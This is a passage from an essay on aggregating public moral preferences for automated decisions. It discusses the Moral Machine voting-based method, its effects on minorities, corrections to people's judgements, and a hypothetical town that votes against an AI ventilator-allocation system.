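The hospital could try to build people's views into the system. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the term *virtual democracy* for proposals in which a computer learns each person's preferences, predicts how they would vote on a new case, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used a four-step method to build such a system for self-driving cars from choices people had made on the Moral Machine website. They argue that since ethicists can't agree on the correct principles, a machine that has run out of technical and legal ways to settle a matter could fall back on what society prefers.

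1. *Collect people's choices.* They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.
2. *Learn a model of each voter.* The program describes every outcome by 23 features, such as how many girls or executives would die. It finds the weights on these features that best explain the voter's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features.
3. *Combine the models* by averaging the weights across all voters. The researchers do this in advance because a car has no time to consult a million models during an accident.
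4. *Decide the new case* by picking the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights. They prove that, for a combined model of this kind, many common voting rules would accept the same winner.

Averaging the voters' weights can give the ventilator to a patient whom no voter put first. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla were scored on chance of survival and expected life-years. Suppose half the voters give survival 80 per cent of the weight, so they put Ben first, and the other half give it 20 per cent, so they put Ana first. The average weight on survival is then 50 per cent, and the ventilator goes to Carla. She is everyone's second choice, so this may be a sensible compromise, but it would surprise some voters.

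Minorities can also do badly under averaging. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a simplified population of two groups, with everyone in a group thinking alike. It shows that the minority gets its way in a smaller proportion of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that this proportion shrinks as the groups disagree more. By the paper's formulas, a 30 per cent minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all cases gets its way in about 26 per cent of the disputes. If it disagrees on five cases in six, that falls to about 13 per cent.

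The results are worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. The majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel out the minority. Sometimes the two groups would keep adjusting their answers forever, but whenever they reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. An all-knowing system would avoid this problem because it wouldn't need to ask people their preferences. But the figures of 26 and 13 per cent were calculated as if everyone answers honestly, so perfect knowledge would not improve them.

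Feffer and colleagues consider choosing one person at random and applying that person's preferences to everybody. A 30 per cent minority would then have a 30 per cent chance of getting its way, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. But this leaves a great deal to chance and ignores everyone else's preferences. They think people with conflicting values may also need to argue with one another, and that a better formula can't replace those arguments.

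### Correcting people's judgements

Giving people a fair share of influence does not help when their views are prejudiced. If 30 per cent of a town's residents want patients with disabilities to come last, settling 30 per cent of disputes in those residents' favour would be proportionate but still wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore correct people's judgements before using them. They begin with a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was half asleep, couldn't look at their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. His considered opinion would be a better guide than his opinion at that moment, and they think the same is true of the public.

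Their method, which they call *artificial improved democracy*, starts by asking people which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. The researchers tidy up the list, check it with new participants, and then ask people to choose between patients whose features conflict. A computer learns to predict each person's choices from the listed features. The researchers can correct for ignorance by giving people more information and seeing whether their choices change. They can correct for confusion by checking whether a feature matters to someone only when the case is complicated. They can correct for bias by leaving out features such as race, and then checking whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

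The idea comes from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The aim is to apply people's own standards more consistently, not to impose someone else's. This is attractive when people disown their prejudices, as they did in the early surveys, where the vast majority said race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney.

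But most participants also said past smoking, drinking and drug use should count. If that is a prejudice, this method may not remove it, because people could still endorse it after learning all the facts. The researchers would then have to keep the prejudice or overrule the public. The more they correct, the better the result may be as evidence of what is right, but the less it reflects what people chose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg seem aware of these limits, since they treat the corrected judgement only as evidence and want the surgeon to use it as a second opinion while still making the decision.

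### A modelled vote is not a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues report that their combined model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options. The comparison involved no actual voters, and the researchers say they couldn't check the result against what the 1.3 million people would really have chosen. In their simulations with invented voters, 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, but the website's visitors had made about 14 each. Later work on food donations did better. Some participants answered about 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices roughly 90 per cent of the time.

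Better models would not turn the predictions into votes. The website's visitors went there to judge imaginary crashes, and nobody had asked them to help govern real cars. The researchers realised only afterwards that they could use the answers to automate decisions. A government couldn't cancel the next election and stay in office because an opinion poll, even a perfect one, showed that it would win. A correct prediction that people would agree to something, such as an operation, is not their agreement. An election also gives people a chance to argue, change their minds and remove whoever is in charge.

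A model could still help people prepare for a real vote. It could show members of a community what standard their choices imply, and how many of them would die under it, before they decide whether to adopt it. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, which tests other voting rules on the Moral Machine data, warns that its results don't show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

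### A town that says no

Suppose a town's hospital repeatedly has one ventilator for three patients like Ana, Ben and Carla. Its doctors always choose the patient with the best prognosis, and they save about 80 people in every hundred such choices. The all-knowing system would save about 95. Independent experts confirm these figures during a month of debate, after which 70 per cent of voters choose to leave the decision with the doctors. Should the hospital use the system anyway?

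An adult may refuse treatment and die, but may not refuse it on a neighbour's behalf. If people's health is unrelated to how they voted, four or five of the 15 extra deaths in every hundred choices will be among people who voted for the system. Some of the dead may be children, who had no vote. Both groups have grounds for complaint, because they would die as a result of the majority's preference for a human decider.

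On the other hand, towns often make decisions that cost lives. A patient's average chance of survival would be about 27 per cent with the doctors and 32 per cent with the system, so refusing the system would cost lives. If the town had voted to keep its library open instead of buying more ventilators, that would also have cost lives, but few people would say that the hospital could seize the library's money. Like keeping the library, refusing the system gives voters something they value, because the decision stays with people they know and can replace.

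Their reasons for voting no also matter. If they wrongly believed the system made mistakes, the hospital could offer a trial that the town could end at any time. If they feared whoever controlled it, the hospital could hand control to the town. But if they wanted to keep the doctors because the doctors had been quietly passing over patients from a poor district, the vote would deserve much less respect, and a court might be right to overrule it.

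With enough ventilators, the town might not have to choose between the system and the doctors. People could register in advance for either one, and the hospital could divide the ventilators between the two groups in proportion to their need. Those who trusted the system would get its benefits without imposing it on anyone else. This wouldn't work with only one ventilator, and somebody would still have to choose for children and for visitors who arrive unconscious.

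The hospital's manager could also use the system in secret and have the doctors announce its choices as their own. That would save the 15 people. But the manager would be taking a power the town had just refused to give, and would have to deceive every family that asked who had decided. The next manager might be equally confident about a much worse system. With 15 lives at stake in every hundred choices, the manager should probably publish the number of deaths and ask for another vote. That position would be harder to defend if waiting would kill everyone in the town.
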